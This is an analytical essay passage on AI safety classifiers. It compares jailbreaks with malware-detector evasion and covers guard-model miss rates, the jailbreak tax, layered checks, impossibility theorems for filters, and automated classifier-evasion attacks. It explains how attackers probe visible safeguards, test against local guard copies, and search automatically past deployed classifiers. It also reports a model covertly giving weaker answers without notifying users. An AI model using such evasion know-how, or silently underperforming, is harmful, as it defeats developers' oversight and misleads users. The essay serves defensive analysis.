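A company can try to withhold the label. Anthropic did this for one kind of request when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, but reversed the decision almost immediately. According to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026), the model's safeguards for cybersecurity and biology openly moved the user to a weaker model. For requests about cutting-edge AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models, Fable 5 still answered, but deliberately less well and without notice to the user. Anthropic disclosed the practice in a 319-page safety document and estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

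Researchers objected within hours, including some AI safety experts who usually side with the company. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access to the best models in this hidden way. Anthropic apologised and said it would make the safeguards visible.

Anthropic's explanation describes a real trade-off between making safeguards visible and releasing them quickly. In a statement quoted in Willison's (2026) *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, the company said that visible safeguards "can be probed, so they have to be robust", which takes time. Hidden safeguards can target a narrower set of requests, so Anthropic could release them quickly and with very few false positives.

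MalGAN depended on probing, because its substitute detector learned entirely from the real detector's labels. An attacker facing a hidden safeguard has to guess from the quality of each answer whether the safeguard has acted. If the safeguard is visible, the attacker can keep changing a request until it is no longer blocked. The developer then has to cover the likely variations as well, and some harmless requests will resemble them. Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives after the change.

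When a safeguard is hidden, people who get a worse answer by mistake can't report the error because they don't know about it, so outsiders have no good way to check the claim of very few false positives. A skilled attacker might still notice the drop in quality by comparing answers from different models.

Fable 5's visible safeguards now make it clear when a request has been flagged. Flagged requests about AI development go to Claude Opus 4.8, and the user is notified every time. Developers who connect their own software to the model also receive a reason for the refusal. This information helps both honest customers and attackers. For example, someone who varies the technique in Amazon's report can tell at once when a version gets past the new classifier.

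Broad, visible safeguards can also block too many harmless requests to be worth keeping. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that in August Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives. Anthropic continued to block work with both peaceful and harmful uses, such as virology and toxicology. A cut that large suggests Anthropic had come to regard most of the blocked requests as harmless.

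### Guard models that anyone can download

The condition that an attacker can freely obtain verdicts holds completely for open guard models, such as Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma. An attacker can download one, query it without limit and compute its gradients. The same was true of Magika, the file-type model whose published weights Gmail was using.

Some of these models miss many attacks even when nobody exploits that access. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, gave two of them 1,097 jailbreak prompts from a public collection. Llama Guard 2 missed 34% and ShieldGemma missed 79%. Both models are fairly small (eight billion and two billion parameters), and newer guard models exist. The comparison lacks false-positive rates, so ShieldGemma may have had a more lenient threshold.

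How much this matters depends on who runs the guarded model. People who run an open model on their own computers can leave out the guard. The risk is greater for a company that puts an unmodified open guard in front of a hosted model. Attackers can test their attempts on their own copy of the guard and send the company only the finished ones, so the company sees little activity that it could log or ban them for.

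The company could retrain the guard on private data, but the Gmail study suggests this would help only until attackers trained enough substitutes.

### What a disguise costs the attacker

Adding unused functions to malware doesn't normally change what it does, however many are added. A disguised request is different because the model has to understand the disguise and answer the question at the same time. If this makes the answer wrong, fooling the classifier doesn't help the attacker.

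Cunningham and colleagues measured the effect with two disguises that attackers had used against the first Constitutional Classifiers. They tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The model answered 74.2% correctly without a disguise, 32.3% with one disguise and 49% with the other.

The damage is greater than it looks, because each question has four possible answers and guessing would score about 25%. Opus 4 started 49.2 percentage points above that level. The first disguise left it only 7.3 points above, removing about 85% of its advantage over guessing. The second disguise removed about half.

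Cunningham and colleagues found the difference between the two scores concerning because it suggests that attackers can probably develop disguises that still get past the classifiers but do less damage to the answers.

Earlier work had given this loss a name. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, defined it as the share of a model's accuracy that a jailbreak destroys:

$$\text{jailbreak tax} = \frac{A_{\text{normal}} - A_{\text{jailbroken}}}{A_{\text{normal}}}$$

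Here *A*<sub>normal</sub> is the accuracy of the unguarded model, and *A*<sub>jailbroken</sub> is its accuracy on the questions it answers after the jailbreak. By this measure, Opus 4 lost about 56% and 34% of its accuracy under the two disguises.

The jailbreak tax is hard to measure on dangerous questions because judging the answers takes an expert. Nikolić and colleagues instead used harmless questions with known answers, mostly in mathematics and biology, and made models refuse them. In one test, they reworded school mathematics problems to be about things like bombs, which triggered the models' existing safety training. They also made a version about things like unicorns and kept a problem only if the model could solve that version, which made it unlikely that the rewording itself caused the errors.

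In a test of eight kinds of jailbreak, some barely reduced the models' accuracy in mathematics, while others reduced it by up to 92%, even though they were similarly good at preventing refusals. A high success rate against a safeguard therefore doesn't mean that the attacker gets useful answers.

Jailbreaks reduce accuracy less in more capable models. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five sets of biology and other science questions. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking the question and kept the best result, as a persistent attacker would. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning lost 7.7%. The jailbroken Opus 4.6 was still more accurate than an unjailbroken Claude Sonnet 4.5 on every set of questions.

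Stronger models seem to do better mainly because they are better at working out what a disguised request means. Haiku 4.5 often failed at that stage, before it could start on the question. Longer and more complicated jailbreaks also tended to lower accuracy more.

The 7.7% average probably understates how much accuracy attackers lose at present. Most of the 28 jailbreaks don't get past Anthropic's current classifiers, so the average includes simple methods that reduce accuracy only a little but also achieve little. Some elaborate disguises got past the classifiers more than half the time, but they reduced the model's accuracy by about a third, close to the 34% loss from the milder of the two disguises tested on Opus 4.

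The loss also depends on the type of task. Across all the models, it averaged 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, which requires a lot of reasoning, and 12.0% on a set that mostly requires recalling facts. In a preliminary test on a longer task that the model had to carry out itself, a version of Opus 4.6 without safety training lost 40%. Zhu and colleagues used only Claude models and harmless questions, so the losses on real requests for help with weapons could differ.

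They advise developers not to count on the tax in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to release. That seems right, because developers don't control the tax and each more capable model may reduce it. At the moment, though, disguising a request often has some drawback for the attacker, whereas MalGAN's additions were supposed to have none.

### Checks on both the request and the answer

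Malware does its harm on the victim's computer, after the detector has let it through. A hosted language model runs on the developer's servers, so the developer has a second chance to stop the attack before the answer reaches the attacker. The attacker has to find a request that looks harmless but makes the model give a harmful answer that also looks harmless.

A second check helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose two classifiers each miss 10% of attacks. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% of attacks get past both, but if they miss exactly the same attacks, 10% still get through.

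Ball and colleagues tested open guard models, and their results give some idea of where real systems fall. They used the same guard to check the requests and then the answers from three different models. The last column is the product of the first two.

| Guard model | Requests that passed | Answers that then passed | Passed both checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2 | 34% | 59–67% | 20–23% |
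| ShieldGemma | 79% | 83–90% | 66–71% |

Checking the answers stopped between a third and two-fifths of the jailbreaks that Llama Guard had let through, but a much smaller share of those that ShieldGemma had let through. The true benefit may be larger, because some of the answers that passed may have been harmless. The models that produced the answers had been modified to answer harmful questions, but a jailbreak can still produce a useless reply.

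Anthropic got a clearer benefit from letting one classifier read the request and the answer together. Red teamers found only one attack on this exchange classifier that got answers to all eight questions in at least half the normal detail, and finding it took 100 hours. Such attacks on the older pair of classifiers took an average of 27 hours to find.

Cunningham and colleagues built the exchange classifier by continuing to run their standard input classifier as the model answered, without training it specially for this task. This suggests that the improvement came from including the whole exchange, since a coded answer is easier to recognise next to the request that set up the code. But the older system used a smaller model to check the answers, so part of the improvement may come from using a larger one.

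Extra checks don't help if one mistake can disable them all, as with the setting that turned off both blocking and logging for Anthropic's contractors. Still, MalGAN never had to get past a second check. MalRNN, one of the byte-level attacks, succeeded much less often when the same file had to evade three detectors.

### A theorem about filters weaker than the model

Safety classifiers are usually much smaller than the models they guard, because a large one would be slow and expensive. Anthropic's final system, for example, used a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 to protect the larger Claude Sonnet 4.5. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that this difference in size can let some attacks past the classifier however it is trained.

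Their main theorem concerns filters that read only the request. Let *G* be any source that produces many different harmless requests. Then there is a language model *M′*, and an attacker *G′* who needs about as much computing time as *G*, such that the attacker's requests can make *M′* give harmful answers and no filter that runs much faster than *M′* can distinguish them from the harmless ones.

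In terms of error rates, any such filter *F* satisfies

$$\Pr_{z \sim G'}[F \text{ blocks } z] \;\approx\; \Pr_{z \sim G}[F \text{ blocks } z]$$

The left side is the filter's detection rate on these attacks, and the right side is its false-positive rate. A filter that blocks 0.05% of harmless requests would therefore catch only about 0.05% of the attacks. To catch 95% of the attacks, a filter would have to block about 95% of harmless requests.

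The proof rests on three assumptions:

- The filter has far less computing power than the model.
- The filter's developers can send requests to the model and study the answers, but the filter can't look inside the model.
- Time-lock puzzles exist. These are problems that are quick to set but take a chosen amount of time to solve, even for someone with many processors. Cryptographers have proposed several, but their security depends on unproven assumptions about which calculations are hard.

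The theorem shows only that at least one vulnerable model exists. Ball and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that the model in their proof may behave in a contrived way. They argue that one example is enough because a filter imposed from outside, for instance by a regulator, should work for any model. Their argument is a good reason to doubt a universal filter, but a weaker objection to a developer's own classifier, which only has to protect one model that the developer can study.

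Some accounts go further than the proof. The headline of Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) implies that every real system must have such a gap. Greg Gluch, who helped prove the theorem, told the magazine that the result gives "a resounding no" to the question of whether developers can align models from outside without understanding how they work inside. This is correct as a statement about guarantees that cover every possible model, but the theorem doesn't establish how often today's models can be attacked in this way or how much effort it would take.

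A second theorem covers filters that read both the request and the answer, and it applies even to filters with more computing power than the model. Here filtering is difficult because the harm itself is hard to recognise. Ball and colleagues point out that filtering answers is trivial if anyone can easily tell whether an answer is harmful. Their example of a harder case is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain kinds of customers. Clear instructions for making a weapon are much easier to judge, so this theorem is less of a threat to the classifiers described here than to future systems whose answers people can't easily evaluate.

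The 2025 version also includes stronger results for a model that cooperates with the attacker, for example by sharing a secret key. In that case, even a filter with much more computing power than the model can fail. This could matter if someone had tampered with the model, but a developer guarding its own product wouldn't normally face it.

The theorems don't cover filters with access to the model's internals. Anthropic's activation probes have this access, so the main theorem doesn't apply to them, however little computing power they use. It also doesn't apply to a classifier as powerful as the model, which a company could afford to run on selected conversations afterwards. In the 2026 version of their paper, Ball and colleagues conclude that effective filtering needs both access to the internals and about as much computing power as the model. They don't prove that these advantages are enough,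 only that filters without them can fail.

### One working file and many correct answers

A malware author needs only one file that gets past the detector and runs, and can then send it to thousands of people. Someone who wants to build a chemical weapon with a model's help may need dozens of answers, and a mistake in any of them could ruin the attempt.

Sharma and colleagues argue that a model must meet three conditions to give a non-expert significant help with such a weapon. It must reliably give accurate information, because the non-expert usually can't check it. It must help with the vast majority of the different questions that come up. Its answers must also be detailed, correct and specific. This is why the researchers tested for universal jailbreaks with ten questions instead of one.

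Even a small jailbreak tax can matter to someone who needs a long series of correct answers and can't check them. Suppose this person needs ten correct answers in a row, and a model without safeguards gets each one right 90% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance of getting all ten right is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. A jailbreak that lowers the model's accuracy by 7.7%, to 83%, reduces that chance to about 16%. One that lowers accuracy by 33.1%, to 60%, reduces the chance to 0.6%.

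The same reasoning doesn't apply to getting past the classifier. A universal jailbreak works on most requests for the same reason each time, so the outcomes aren't independent. If they were, and each of ten requests had a 50% chance of passing, all ten would pass only about once in a thousand attempts. An attacker who has found a universal jailbreak is in much the same position as the malware author with a reusable file.

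The higher bar also protects against only some kinds of misuse. An attacker who wants code that exploits a software flaw may need only one good answer, and can run the code to test it and ask again if it fails. A chemistry expert might likewise need help with only one step and be able to recognise a wrong answer. The malware comparison holds quite well in these cases, and a classifier that stops every universal jailbreak could still let through the one answer the attacker needs.

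Developers therefore need different tests for different harms. The number of questions a jailbreak gets the model to answer is a sensible measure when the user is a non-expert with a long project. For cyberattacks, a better measure might be how long a skilled person takes to get one working result they couldn't have got elsewhere.

### Automated search

MalGAN's generator could alter thousands of programs without anyone working on each one. This is harder to repeat against a hosted safety classifier because the attacker can't compute its gradients, each query may cost money and leaves a record, and small changes to a sentence can change its meaning. Most of the red teaming described earlier was also done by people, who get tired or bored and need to be paid.

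Zhu and colleagues report that, despite these obstacles, an automated attack got past Anthropic's deployed classifiers on nearly all of a small set of harmful test requests, with almost no loss in the quality of the model's answers. This is the strongest evidence that the malware result applies to AI safety classifiers, because the attack is automated and largely avoids the loss of quality that most disguises cause.

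The test used only 25 harmful requests, and the accuracy figures came from separate, harmless questions. Zhu and colleagues also work at Anthropic, whereas an outsider would have had to complete the search before the company noticed and banned the accounts involved. Their success therefore shows little about how well monitoring protects the classifiers.

A similar problem can arise without an attacker. If a developer uses a safety classifier's score to train a model, the model takes the generator's place, because training rewards every answer the classifier labels harmless, including harmful answers it misses.

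The attack by Zhu and colleagues corresponds to MalGAN's first success, before Hu and Tan began retraining their detector. To extend the comparison, researchers could retrain the safety classifier on the attack's output, run the search again and count how many more queries it takes. Monitoring and bans would have more time to work if that number rose with each round, but quick retraining would give the developer little lasting protection if it fell as sharply as MalGAN's did.
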